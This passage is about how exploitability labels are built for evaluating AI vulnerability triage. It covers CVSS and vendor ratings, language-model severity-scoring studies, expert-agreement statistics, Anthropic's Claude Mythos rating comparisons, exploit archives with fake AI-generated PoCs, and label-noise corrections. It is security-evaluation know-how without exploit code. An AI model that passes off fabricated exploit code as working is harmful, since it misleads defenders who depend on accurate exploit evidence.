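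According to Suciu and colleagues, Red Hat starts from CVSS and adds its experts' judgement of how the bug affects Red Hat products. This makes the rating more useful to Red Hat's customers but less useful as a general label. For example, a dataset that recorded "Moderate" as "not exploitable" would mislabel the c-ares bug on ChromeOS.

Browser vendors presume that memory corruption is exploitable unless they have good reason to think otherwise. Under Chrome's severity guidelines, the rating of such a bug depends largely on where the corruption happens. Corruption that a web page can cause in the main browser process is normally Critical, and corruption inside the sandboxed process that displays pages is normally High. Neither rating requires a working exploit. In its Firefox advisories, Mozilla often groups many memory-safety bugs under one CVE and presumes that, with enough effort, attackers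 could have exploited some of them to run code.

In a test set, this presumption produces false positives. Mozilla applies it to "some" of the bugs in a group, so marking every bug in the group as exploitable overstates Mozilla's claim.

Pooling ratings from several vendors mixes these biases. A harmless overflow in a browser is likely to be labelled exploitable, while an exploitable bug in a Linux package may be labelled not exploitable. An AI system could then raise its score by recognising the vendor, without learning anything about exploitability.

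### Ratings compared with functional exploits

Suciu and colleagues tested how well three of these ratings identified bugs that got a functional exploit within a year of disclosure. For each rating, they tried every possible cut-off, counting bugs at or above it as predicted to be exploitable.

| Rating | Bugs tested | Highest precision at any cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 3 exploitability | Those with a version 3 score, out of 103,137 | 0.19 |
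| Microsoft Exploitability Index | 1,100 | 0.45 |
| Red Hat severity | 3,030 | 0.45 |

Even at the best cut-off for CVSS exploitability, at least 81% of the selected bugs had no recorded exploit. One reason is that a bug that can only crash a server may have the maximum value, as in the worked example above. Exploited bugs can also have low values. CVE-2018-8174, an Internet Explorer bug that attackers exploited, had a CVSS exploitability value of 1.6, lower than 91% of vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited CVE-2018-8440, a Windows bug with a value of 1.8, within two days of a public PoC.

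Only 9% of CVSS scores were available on the day of disclosure, and the ratings did not change when new exploits or techniques appeared. Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* describes the lack of change as intended, because a base score "is not expected to change" once the vendor has set it.

But the precision figures are probably too low. Suciu and colleagues drew their exploit labels from public and commercial sources and call the total a lower bound. They also dropped any exploit that they could not date to within a year of disclosure. A bug with a secret or late exploit therefore counted as a false positive for any rating that flagged it. If only half of the exploitable bugs had a positive label, and the missing ones were spread evenly across the ratings, the true maximum precision would be 0.38 for CVSS exploitability and 0.90 for the other two. Nobody knows the real labelling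 rate, so the test cannot establish how accurate Microsoft's and Red Hat's experts were.

Precision also depends on how common exploits are in the sample. At the lowest cut-off, every scored bug counts as exploitable, so precision equals the share of scored bugs with a recorded exploit. For CVSS version 3, that share can't have been above 19%. The three samples covered different bugs, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.45 does not prove that the vendors' ratings are better than CVSS.

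### How language models misjudge severity

Some evaluators ask a language model for a CVSS score and check it against the published one. Feng, Li and Zhang did this in *Narratives Mislead* (October 2026), using reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outside researchers for finding bugs. Their benchmark contains 240 reports for which the vendor and the researcher agreed on all eight CVSS metrics. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several small open models, with up to four styles of prompt.

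The best combination of model and prompt predicted the correct severity level for 49.6% of the reports. Always answering "Medium" would have scored 39.2%. Training small models on other reports raised the best result to 56.3%, but the authors chose the training settings using the benchmark itself, so this figure is optimistic.

The models tended to overestimate severity. Every combination overestimated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overestimated 91%. Depending on the combination, between 5% and 42% of answers were wrong by two or more severity levels. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. Feng and colleagues point out that a high score requires only one plausible route to serious damage, while a low score requires evidence that no such route exists, which reports seldom provide. Negative exploitability labels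 are hard to establish for the same reason.

The authors read the models' reasoning on four reports and identified three recurring mistakes:

- **Treating possible damage as actual damage.** One bug let an attacker overwrite files, and the report mentioned that this could lead to further attacks. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "None", because the bug disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer chose "High".
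- **Confusing severe damage with a change of scope.** The CVSS specification includes an example in which a Microsoft Word bug exposes all of a computer's system files, but the scope stays unchanged. All eight models answered "Changed".
- **Filling gaps with the worst case.** When a report left out a detail, the models often noted the omission and then chose a more severe rating.

Some errors were arithmetic. Two models produced metrics that give a score of 10.0 but reported 9.8. An evaluator can avoid such errors by asking only for the metrics and calculating the score separately.

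The main experiment did not include the strongest current models, so its accuracy figures give little evidence about them. The benchmark also has few obvious parallels with crash triage, since 69 of the 240 reports concern cross-site scripting, a flaw in web pages. Feng and colleagues tried a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. It made no arithmetic errors, but it still assumed damage that a report had not claimed.

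That report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could use this to take over an account and scored the bug 6.1. When given a reorganised version of the report that separated the observed effect from the researcher's claims, the model scored it 4.2. This was closer to the NVD score of 3.5 but further from the Huntr score of 8.1, so whether the answer improved depends on which published score is used as the reference. The two published scores differed on three of the four reports.

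Agreement on individual metrics is more informative than agreement on the total score. A model that gets the attack vector and required privileges right has correctly identified what access an attacker needs, which is one of the five conditions behind an exploitability label. These metrics can be unclear for a library such as c-ares, because they depend on the program that uses it. In the four-report trial, the models marked both metrics as undetermined for all three library bugs when the prompt allowed that answer.

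Agreement on impact is much weaker evidence for memory-safety bugs. If a model and an assessor both rate a heap overflow as High for confidentiality, integrity and availability, they may simply have made the same assumption about code execution. If they disagree, the published score doesn't show whether the model misread the bug or noticed a limit on the attacker that the assessor missed.

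## Expert judgement and consensus

To avoid labels based on a worst-case assumption, an evaluator can ask several experts whether each crash is exploitable and use the answer they agree on as a consensus label. This takes far more effort than downloading a score, and the label's quality depends on how the evaluator organises the experts' work.

### How experts arrive at a label

An expert given only a sanitizer report can do little more than apply rules like those of !exploitable. With the source code, the PoC and a running copy of the target as well, the expert can check what an attacker controls. The question put to experts must also specify the five conditions that a complete label depends on. Otherwise, two experts may disagree only because one is thinking of a phone and the other of a server.

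Each expert should answer before seeing anyone else's answer, because experts tend to shift towards opinions they have already seen. If the labels will be used to score an AI system, the experts should not see its answer either. An expert who starts from the AI's answer and corrects only the obvious mistakes will produce labels that make the AI look more accurate than it is.

Ordinary practice is less strict. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) surveyed 196 people who rate vulnerabilities with CVSS. Of these, 55% said co-workers always or often review their scores, and an average of ten people take part in one assessment. The median assessment took five minutes, which is long enough to recognise a type of bug, but Project Zero needed eight person-weeks to exploit the Dolby flaw.

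Experts can settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by deferring to a senior colleague. Wunder and colleagues used discussion when they sorted 311 written comments from their survey. Two researchers practised on 40 comments, revised their instructions, sorted all the comments and discussed their differences until they agreed on every one. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the most confident person win. An evaluator should therefore keep the original answers, which show how much the experts disagreed before the discussion.

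### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can look high simply because most crashes belong to one class. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each answer. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose two experts judge the same 100 crashes:

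| | Expert B: exploitable | Expert B: not exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: exploitable** | 2 | 5 |
| **Expert A: not exploitable** | 5 | 88 |

The two experts agree on 90 of the 100 crashes, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each expert calls 7% of the crashes exploitable, so *p*ₑ is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If the experts had instead agreed on 45 exploitable and 45 non-exploitable crashes, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.80.

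*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cautions that imbalanced classes are normal in security work and that a low kappa does not necessarily mean the ratings are poor. In this example, though, the experts agreed on only two of the 12 crashes that at least one of them called exploitable. An evaluator should publish the whole table, because readers can't work that out from the 90% agreement or the kappa of 0.23.

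Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of 17 risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.20. Its 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, which includes zero, the value for no agreement beyond chance.

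### Weighing raters of unequal skill

A majority vote gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates each rater's error rates from the answers alone. It starts by treating the majority answer on each crash as provisionally true. It then estimates how often each expert says "exploitable" when the provisional answer is "exploitable" and when it is "not exploitable". It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each crash is exploitable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

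Giving each expert two rates accounts for the expert's habits as well as skill. If an expert calls almost everything exploitable, the model gives little weight to that expert's "yes" and a lot to a "no".

Suppose a fifth of all crashes are exploitable. One expert recognises 90% of the exploitable crashes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Two weaker experts each recognise 60% and wrongly flag 30%. If the strong expert says "yes" to a crash and both weaker ones say "no", the majority label is "not exploitable", but the model gives a 60% chance that the crash is exploitable.

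The standard model assumes that experts make mistakes independently. If most of them share a false belief, it treats their agreement as a sign of skill and gives less weight to the dissenter who is right.

### How consistently people rate the same bug

Wunder and colleagues had each of their 196 participants score four security problems from a set of eight. Two of the eight were out-of-bounds writes, one in Adobe Acrobat and one in Google Chrome. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, and classed anything up to 0.20 as very poor.

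| Bug and CVSS metric | How participants answered | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, attack vector | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Acrobat, attack vector | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Chrome, scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.05 |
| Acrobat, scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 |

The official CVSS examples include the answers to both attack vector questions (network for Chrome, local for Acrobat), so a large minority contradicted the documentation. About 30% of participants had never read it. Those who consulted it while scoring did better, but years of experience with CVSS made no difference.

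Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of their original problems again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. For the Acrobat bug, 15 of 27 people repeated their earlier level, six chose a lower one and six chose a higher one. Averaging over many raters would remove much of this kind of inconsistency, because as many people raised their rating as lowered it.

The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, since Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and bugs that experienced raters had described as contentious. They also did not analyse agreement on impact, because those ratings depend too heavily on details of the affected system. Impact is the judgement most relevant to exploitability, since it is where an assessor decides whether a memory error could allow code execution. The results therefore show that people disagree about the access an attacker needs,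 but not how often they disagree about what an attacker could do with corrupted memory.

Wunder and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments. Holm and Afridi had 384 participants score vulnerabilities with CVSS version 2, and 38% of the resulting severity levels differed from the NVD's. Allodi and colleagues asked 73 people to score 30 vulnerabilities. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but even those two groups produced a wide range of scores. In that experiment, unlike in Wunder's, accuracy rose with work experience.

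Raters can agree much more closely. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people used a shared rubric to rate threats to a payment protocol, after two practice examples. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92% of the time. But a shared rubric can make people agree without making them right, and nobody checked these ratings against actual attacks.

Collecting scores from existing rating systems can't replace polling experts. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted scores into ten bins and found almost no agreement between CVSS and the Exploitability Index (kappa of 0.01), which is unsurprising because the two systems measure different things.

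### Anthropic's 198 reports

In April 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings with those of professional contractors on 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. The contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98% (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*).

A second run of Mythos Preview filtered out bugs it rated as minor, and Anthropic sent the most severe of the rest to the contractors, so the reports were not a random sample of the model's findings. The comparison therefore provides almost no information about false negatives, the dangerous bugs that the model dismissed, and nobody can calculate recall from it.

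Carlini and colleagues do not say whether the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a glossary for the company's public record of its findings, specifies that Claude's rating is recorded before any outside review, so reviewers cannot have influenced it, but it could still have influenced their ratings. Even with the rating hidden, a contractor who checks the model's report reads its explanation of the bug, which could also influence the contractor's judgement.

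Anthropic sends each finding to only one of six security firms, so the ratings are not consensus labels, and the comparison does not estimate how often two firms would agree.

Anthropic has since published a larger comparison with the full breakdown, covering 1,868 findings by 2 November 2026:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
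| **High** | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| **Medium** | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| **Low** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Exact agreement was 88.0%, and 97.9% of the ratings were within one level. The second figure is weak evidence of agreement, because the firms rated only 55 findings "low" and a system that always answered "high" would have been within one level of them in 97.1% of cases. The measure was also lenient in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where two assessors scored 30 security controls on a four-level scale and agreed exactly on 60% but within one level on 96.7%.

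Exact agreement is more informative. Claude's ratings matched the firms' 88% of the time, compared with 65% for always answering "high", and kappa for the table is about 0.78. Claude was least reliable when it rated a bug "critical"; the firms kept only 170 of those 302 ratings. Overall, they lowered 169 ratings and raised 56. Anthropic attributes the differences to the firms taking account of each project's own severity rules, which Claude does not have.

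These figures depend heavily on which findings are included. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real bugs but only 62.4% as high or critical. In the November table, the firms rated 96% of Claude's high and critical findings as high or critical. That table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists bugs the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports the most severe bugs first, so those that reviewers downgraded or rejected are less likely to appear. This probably explains much of the gap, although the two sets also cover different periods and models.

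Security researcher Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the 89% figure "impressive, but incomplete" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. They objected that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model reported bugs that did not exist. They wrote that other models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent flaws in patched code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised Anthropic for extrapolating from 198 reviews to thousands of severe vulnerabilities.

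Anthropic later published figures that address part of this, though it did not present them as a reply. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. They had not reviewed the rest, so the false alarm rate for unfiltered output, which Schneier and Lie asked about, is still unknown. The sample size is a lesser problem. For a random sample of 198, an agreement rate of 89% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Reviewing more reports chosen in the same way would narrow that margin but would not make the sample representative.

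None of these figures measures whether Claude can judge exploitability. A firm can confirm a bug and rate its severity without trying to exploit it. Anthropic's count of real bugs includes some in code that an attacker can't normally reach. The published findings also include login bypasses and database injection flaws, which have little to do with crash triage. Garrity notes in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger omits the CVSS metrics behind the ratings, so Claude and the firms may have applied different standards.

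### When the experts were wrong

In July 2014 Tavis Ormandy, a Project Zero researcher, disclosed a bug in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The bug wrote a single zero byte past the end of a heap buffer. Ormandy thought it was exploitable, but others doubted that such a small error could defeat the checks in a modern memory allocator. Ormandy (2014) recounts in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find() exploit* that the doubters largely dismissed the bug and downgraded its severity. That August, Project Zero published an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a 32-bit Fedora Linux system.

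Evans (2014), who wrote the exploit with Ormandy, describes several approaches that failed. The one that worked relied partly on an unrelated memory leak in the target program, which nobody could have found by studying the overflow alone. The doubts had some basis, since on Ubuntu a different path length would normally have made the stray byte harmless. But the general claim was wrong. Evans recalls that a one-byte overflow on the stack had surprised people in the same way in 1998, and the c-ares exploit provided another example two years after his own.

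Ivanti, a maker of remote-access equipment, misjudged a stack overflow in which the attacker could write only digits and full stops. According to SecurityWeek, the company "determined [it] not to be exploitable as remote code execution". Ivanti fixed the overflow in February 2025 as an ordinary product bug, without assigning a CVE. Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025) reports that on 3 April Ivanti acknowledged that attackers had used the bug to run code on customers' devices. Until then, a dataset built from CVEs would have omitted the bug.

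F5's BIG-IP, a product that manages network traffic, had a similar case. F5's *BigIP APM Vulnerability* (2025), the CVE record from that October, classes the flaw as a stack-based buffer overflow. F5 at first treated it as a way to crash the system, with a CVSS score of 7.5. By the end of March 2026 it was classified as remote code execution, and NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) warned of reports that attackers were exploiting it.

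Experts also overestimate exploitability. In October 2022 the OpenSSL project warned of a bug it rated Critical, which let an attacker overwrite four bytes on the stack. It gave several organisations a week's notice, and they tested the bug on real platforms. OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022) explains that on some Linux distributions the four bytes landed in a buffer not yet in use and did no harm, while on many other platforms stack protection would usually turn the attack into a crash. The project lowered the rating to High before publishing the fix. It did not declare the bug unexploitable, because some untested combination of compiler and platform might still allow code execution.

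These cases can't show how often experts are wrong, because a mistaken "not exploitable" becomes public only if somebody later exploits the bug, and correct verdicts rarely make news. Only the glibc case is clear evidence of a mistaken consensus, since many people across organisations doubted that the bug was exploitable, and for the same reason. Ivanti and F5 each assessed their bugs internally, and outsiders cannot tell whether anybody there dissented.

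Adding experts reduces only the errors they make independently. If three experts each misjudge 20% of crashes independently, their majority is wrong on about 10%, and with nine experts the figure falls to 2%. But if all nine wrongly believe that allocator checks stop every one-byte overflow, they will mislabel every exploitable crash of that kind, and adding more experts who share the belief won't help. Their agreement, as measured by kappa, would be high, and a Dawid–Skene model would rate them as reliable.

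In the glibc and OpenSSL cases, people corrected the label by testing the bug. An evaluator can make such tests easier by asking experts to record why they consider a crash unexploitable. Unlike a bare "no", a reason such as "the allocator's checks prevent it" is a specific claim that others can try to refute. The reasons would also help when experts and an AI system agree, since a model trained on security discussions may have learned the same false rule as the experts.

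## Whether a public exploit exists

In the glibc case, experts could not settle whether the bug was exploitable until someone produced a working exploit. Many researchers publish their exploits, so an evaluator can label a bug "exploitable" if a public exploit exists and "not exploitable" if none does. The positive labels seem more reliable than severity ratings, because someone appears to have exploited the bug rather than assumed it could be exploited. How reliable they are depends on what the published file does and who checked it. The negative labels are reliable only if people tried to write exploits and would have published any that worked.

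### How an exploit enters a public collection

Exploit-DB is a free archive run by the security training company OffSec, and anyone can submit to it by email. Its *Exploit Database Submissions Guidelines* require exploit or proof-of-concept code and the version of the affected software, but a CVE only "if applicable". The staff handle dozens of submissions a day and test them in a lab "when possible". An entry therefore shows only that the staff accepted the code as relevant. The code may do no more than crash the target, and the staff may never have run it.

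Metasploit, Rapid7's open-source toolkit for testing defences, sets a higher standard. Its *Acceptance Guidelines* say that an exploit module should give the user a shell (a command line on the target) and that contributors should list only the systems they tested it on. The project also asks its core developers not to merge their own code without another person's review. Rapid7's *Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2012) describes a further check of whether each module works, but acknowledges that no lab can reproduce every configuration in use.

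A Metasploit exploit module is good evidence that an exploit works on the listed targets, though not always reliably. Metasploit ranks modules by reliability and normally bars memory-corruption exploits from the top rank, which is for exploits that never crash the service. The "Low" rank means that an exploit succeeds less than half the time on common platforms. "Manual" can mean a success rate of 15% or less, although some modules get this rank only because the user must configure them. An evaluator has to decide whether such low success rates count as exploitability. An exploit that works one time in ten is still a serious threat if the target restarts after each crash and the attacker can try again.

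Metasploit's standards also exclude some working exploits. Modules should not depend on exact timing or on heap states that the attacker cannot control, but exploits for memory-safety bugs often do. Exploit-DB rejects bugs that require administrator access. Because of these rules, a bug can be missing from either collection even if somebody has exploited it.

GitHub has no comparable entry check, so anyone can create a repository named after a CVE. Some companies filter these repositories for their customers, including VulnCheck, which uses human analysts and automated block lists to compile its own exploit database. Without such filtering, a GitHub label shows only that someone created a repository mentioning the bug.

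### Empty, fake and crash-only entries

From January to mid-August 2026, VulnCheck's researchers reviewed more than 17,800 PoCs and write-ups, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they accepted about 45% of the GitHub repositories they reviewed in 2026, down from about 51% previously.

The team rejected repositories most often because they contained no exploit. Some were empty placeholders or AI-written summaries, and others held scripts that only check whether a system is vulnerable. The second most common reason was fake AI-generated exploits, which look like real exploit code but don't work. One of Peterson's examples claims to exploit an out-of-bounds write in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections. The team also rejected malware, copies of other repositories, deliberately unreadable code and links to exploits for sale.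 Peterson warns that many commercial security products take in proof-of-concept exploits from GitHub without checking them, so a dataset built from such a product can contain the same errors.

The 45% figure applies to repositories, not bugs. A famous bug may have dozens of fake exploits and one real one, and its positive label is then still correct. *AEAS* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for both. They collected 611 supposed exploits for 64 vulnerabilities from GitHub and the wider web, and an evaluator tried each one on a vulnerable system.

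| Result | Supposed exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the intended effect | 314 | 51.4% |
| Only confirmed that the bug was present | 115 | 18.8% |
| Failed | 182 | 29.8% |

Of the 611, 36 had no code. Of the 64 vulnerabilities, 47 had at least one functional exploit, seven had only a PoC that confirmed the bug, and ten had nothing that worked. An evaluator who counted every search result as a functional exploit would therefore have been wrong about 17 of the 64 bugs, or 27%. The sample came from applications that professional attack teams often encounter and was not limited to memory-safety bugs, so the rate for crashes may differ.

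Crash-only PoCs are harder to spot than empty repositories because they work as intended. In 2012, Metasploit had a module for CVE-2012-0002, a use-after-free bug in Windows Remote Desktop. According to Rapid7's *10 hottest metasploit exploit and auxiliary modules in april* (2012), it was probably the toolkit's most popular module, but it only crashed the target. People had suggested that attackers could also use the bug to run code, and Metasploit's developers organised a search for a way to do it, but nobody had publicly shown one at that point. A dataset that counted every Metasploit module as an exploit would have labelled the bug "exploitable" based only on a crash.

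The programming language of a PoC gives a rough idea of how common this problem is. Suciu and colleagues collected 48,709 public PoCs and checked whether other sources reported a functional exploit for the same bugs. They found such reports for 92% of the bugs with a PoC in Ruby, the language of Metasploit modules, but for 30% of those with a PoC in C.

### Reproducing 368 memory-safety bugs

Even a genuine PoC may fail when someone else runs it. In the most thorough study of this problem for memory-safety bugs, *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce 368 bugs in Linux software reported over 17 years. They drew 291 from a random sample of CVEs and 77 from Exploit-DB entries without a CVE.

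Five experienced analysts followed a fixed procedure: gather the reports, set up the operating system, build the software and run the PoC. They could use only the information in the reports and a set of default choices. If a report did not name an operating system, for example, they used a Linux version from about the same year. If no PoC was available, they recorded a failure. If one analyst failed, the others tried.

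The analysts could seldom reproduce a vulnerability using reports from a single website. Exploit-DB covered 156 of the CVEs, and the analysts reproduced 46 of them (29%) from its information alone. Success rates for the other four sites ranged from 4.5% to 43.8%. When the analysts combined everything they could find by following references, they reproduced 182 of the 291 CVEs and 20 of the 77 other bugs, or 55% overall.

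| Missing from the combined reports | Reproduced bugs (202) | Bugs not reproduced (166) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation options | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| Software configuration | 94.1% | 80.1% |
| Operating system | 17.3% | 29.5% |
| How to trigger the bug with the PoC | 6.9% | 50.0% |
| The PoC itself | 0% | 25.9% |

Most reports left out the installation options, but the defaults usually worked. Missing trigger instructions and missing PoCs were much more common among the failures.

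The team then spent another 2,000 hours debugging the failures and reproduced 151 more bugs, raising the total to 353 of 368 (96%). They corrected errors in 33 PoC files. Three bugs in coreutils, a set of basic Linux commands, existed only in versions with a patch from the Linux distributor SUSE, but the report listed coreutils 8.6 in general as vulnerable. Anyone testing the PoC on Ubuntu would therefore have concluded that it was fake.

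More than nine in ten of the initial failures were therefore real bugs that took more work to reproduce. An evaluator who runs a PoC once and sees no crash should record "not reproduced" rather than "not exploitable", which is a much stronger claim. Mu and colleagues counted any crash as a success, so the 96% success rate shows that the bugs existed but not that attackers could have exploited them.

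### Why an exploitable bug may have no public exploit

Vulnerabilities often have no public exploit because nobody has tried to write one. Writing an exploit takes time, and people choose targets that offer money, reputation or access. Shen and colleagues nevertheless give a low default score to any vulnerability without a public exploit, because they take the absence as a sign that exploitation is difficult. But in their own evaluation, experts judged that the system had underrated CVE-2017-3506, which has reliable exploits that the system had not downloaded.

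Other exploits are private. Some are sold in commercial packs such as Canvas and D2, so a dataset built only from free sources will miss any that appear nowhere else. In December 2020 the security company FireEye published a list of 16 vulnerabilities after somebody stole its functional exploits for them. Companies rarely reveal which exploits they hold, so outsiders cannot count the private ones.

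A quick fix can also remove the incentive to write an exploit, because an exploit has little value to an attacker or a researcher if developers patch the bug before the faulty version reaches many users. The faulty build is as exploitable as before, but probably nobody will demonstrate it.

Some public exploits never become labels in a dataset with one row per CVE, because the bug has no CVE. Of the 1,219 exploits for Linux memory-safety bugs that Mu and colleagues found on Exploit-DB, 316 (26%) had no CVE. The share without one is larger when all bug types are counted. Baines's *A Follow-up to the Exploit-DB and 0day.today Comparison* found that only a little over half of Exploit-DB's roughly 45,000 exploits had a CVE. On 0day.today, a rival site with about 38,000 exploits, about 20% did.

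The remaining reason is that exploits can appear long after disclosure. Suciu and colleagues had data on 15 of the 16 vulnerabilities on FireEye's list, but could not find out when an exploit first appeared for four of them. For the other 11, the first evidence emerged between one and 412 days after disclosure, with a median of 29 days. A dataset with a one-year cut-off would have labelled the slowest of these "not exploitable". The collections can cause delays too, since VulnCheck notes that Exploit-DB went on hiatus for a time.

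### A dataset built from twelve sources

Combining many sources can reduce these gaps. Suciu and colleagues did this for 103,137 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and March 2020, the same dataset they used to test severity ratings. They used 12 sources, six for functional exploits and six for real attacks. Bugtraq and Tenable appear in both groups.

| Type of evidence | Sources | Vulnerabilities |
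|---|---|---|
| A CVSS field that rates exploit code as "Functional" or "High" | IBM X-Force, Tenable | 28,009 |
| A module in an exploit toolkit | Metasploit, Canvas, D2 | 2,547 |
| Text reporting a functional exploit | Bugtraq | 1,569 |
| Reports of real attacks | Symantec, Contagio, AlienVault, Bugtraq, Skybox, Tenable | 4,084 |

The CVSS field in the first row is the version 3 measure of exploit maturity. The NVD does not keep it up to date, so the team took it from two companies that do. For Bugtraq, a vulnerability database, they wrote rules that search for phrases such as "A commercial exploit is available." They discarded any evidence that they could not date to within a year of disclosure. This left 32,093 vulnerabilities (31%) with a functional exploit, and the team labeled the other 71,044 as negatives.

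At least 23,893 of the positive labels, or 74%, must rest only on the CVSS field from IBM or Tenable, because the last three rows of the table cover at most 8,200 vulnerabilities between them. The dataset is therefore less broadly supported than its number of sources suggests. Suciu and colleagues assume that false positives are rare enough to ignore. This is more plausible for these curated sources than for raw GitHub repositories, but they did not test it by running the exploits.

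### Two types of label noise

Suciu and colleagues distinguish two ways positive labels can go missing. Noise is class-dependent if every truly exploitable bug has the same chance of being mislabelled, so a single labelling rate *c* describes the whole dataset. Noise is feature-dependent if the chance also varies with properties of the bug, such as its type or platform, so *c* differs between groups.

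Late and secret exploits alone produce class-dependent noise. Feature-dependent noise arises when a source covers some products better than others. Symantec, for example, had no product for Linux, so its attack records would not include Linux exploits. In a test set built from such records, an AI system that judged Windows and Linux bugs equally well would seem to raise more false alarms on Linux.

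To look for this kind of bias, the team ran chi-squared tests on all 12 sources. Suppose that 10% of all vulnerabilities are memory errors and that a source lists exploits for 1,000 vulnerabilities. If the source's coverage were independent of bug type, about 100 of the 1,000 should be memory errors. The test compares the observed counts with the expected ones:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

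A large total would be unlikely if coverage and bug type were independent. The team tested each source against six common bug types and two platforms, Windows and Linux, for a total of 96 tests. They used a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to account for the number of tests.

Every source depended on at least four of the eight features. All 12 depended on cross-site scripting and on CWE-119, the category for reading or writing outside the bounds of a memory buffer. Eleven depended on Windows and 11 on Linux, but only three depended on path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder.

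These results do not prove that the labels are wrong, because an accurate source would show the same dependence if memory errors really are easier or harder to exploit than other bugs. With over 100,000 vulnerabilities, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and the published results don't give the size or direction of the difference. But if the dependence comes partly from uneven coverage, no single labelling rate will fit both memory-safety bugs and the rest of the dataset.

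### A simulation of missing labels

The team then measured how much feature-dependent noise could harm a classifier that predicts exploits. They chose one feature at a time, such as CWE-119, and labeled every training example that had it as not exploited. Depending on the feature, this made 5% to 20% of the negative training labels wrong. They trained the classifier on the altered labels and tested it on the original ones.

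They compared standard training with three corrections. Label regularisation pushes the classifier's predictions for negative examples towards the expected share of hidden positives. Forward correction instead reduces the penalty for disagreeing with a negative label. If the classifier gives a bug a probability *p* of being exploitable and the label is negative, the penalties are:

standard penalty = −ln(1 − *p*)

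forward-corrected penalty = −ln(1 − *cp*)

The product *cp* is the probability that the bug is exploitable and has a positive label. With *p* = 0.9, the standard penalty is 2.30. If only half of exploitable bugs have a positive label, the corrected penalty is 0.60, so training pushes the classifier less strongly away from a prediction that may be right. The third method, which the team developed, applies this correction only to bugs with the affected feature.

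The classifier had a precision of 0.83 at a recall of 0.8 with unaltered labels. The table shows its precision at the same recall after the team removed the positive labels for one bug type.

| Bug type with labels removed | Standard training | Label regularisation | Forward correction | Feature-specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| SQL injection | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
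| Memory errors (CWE-119) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

For the other five features, standard training lost at most 0.03. The harm did not depend only on the amount of noise. Removing either the cross-site scripting labels or the memory-error labels made 14% of the negative labels wrong, but removing the cross-site scripting labels did five times as much harm.

Forward correction did not improve results for any of the three bug types in the table, even though the team gave it the exact share of wrong labels. It treats every negative label as equally likely to be wrong, but the errors were all in one group. Label regularisation was worse than standard training for seven of the eight features. The feature-specific correction worked best but needed more information. The team had to know which feature was affected and needed a small set of correctly labelled bugs (51 for memory errors) to estimate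 the error rate. Some estimates were poor (0.87 instead of 0.35 for Windows), but the correction still helped.

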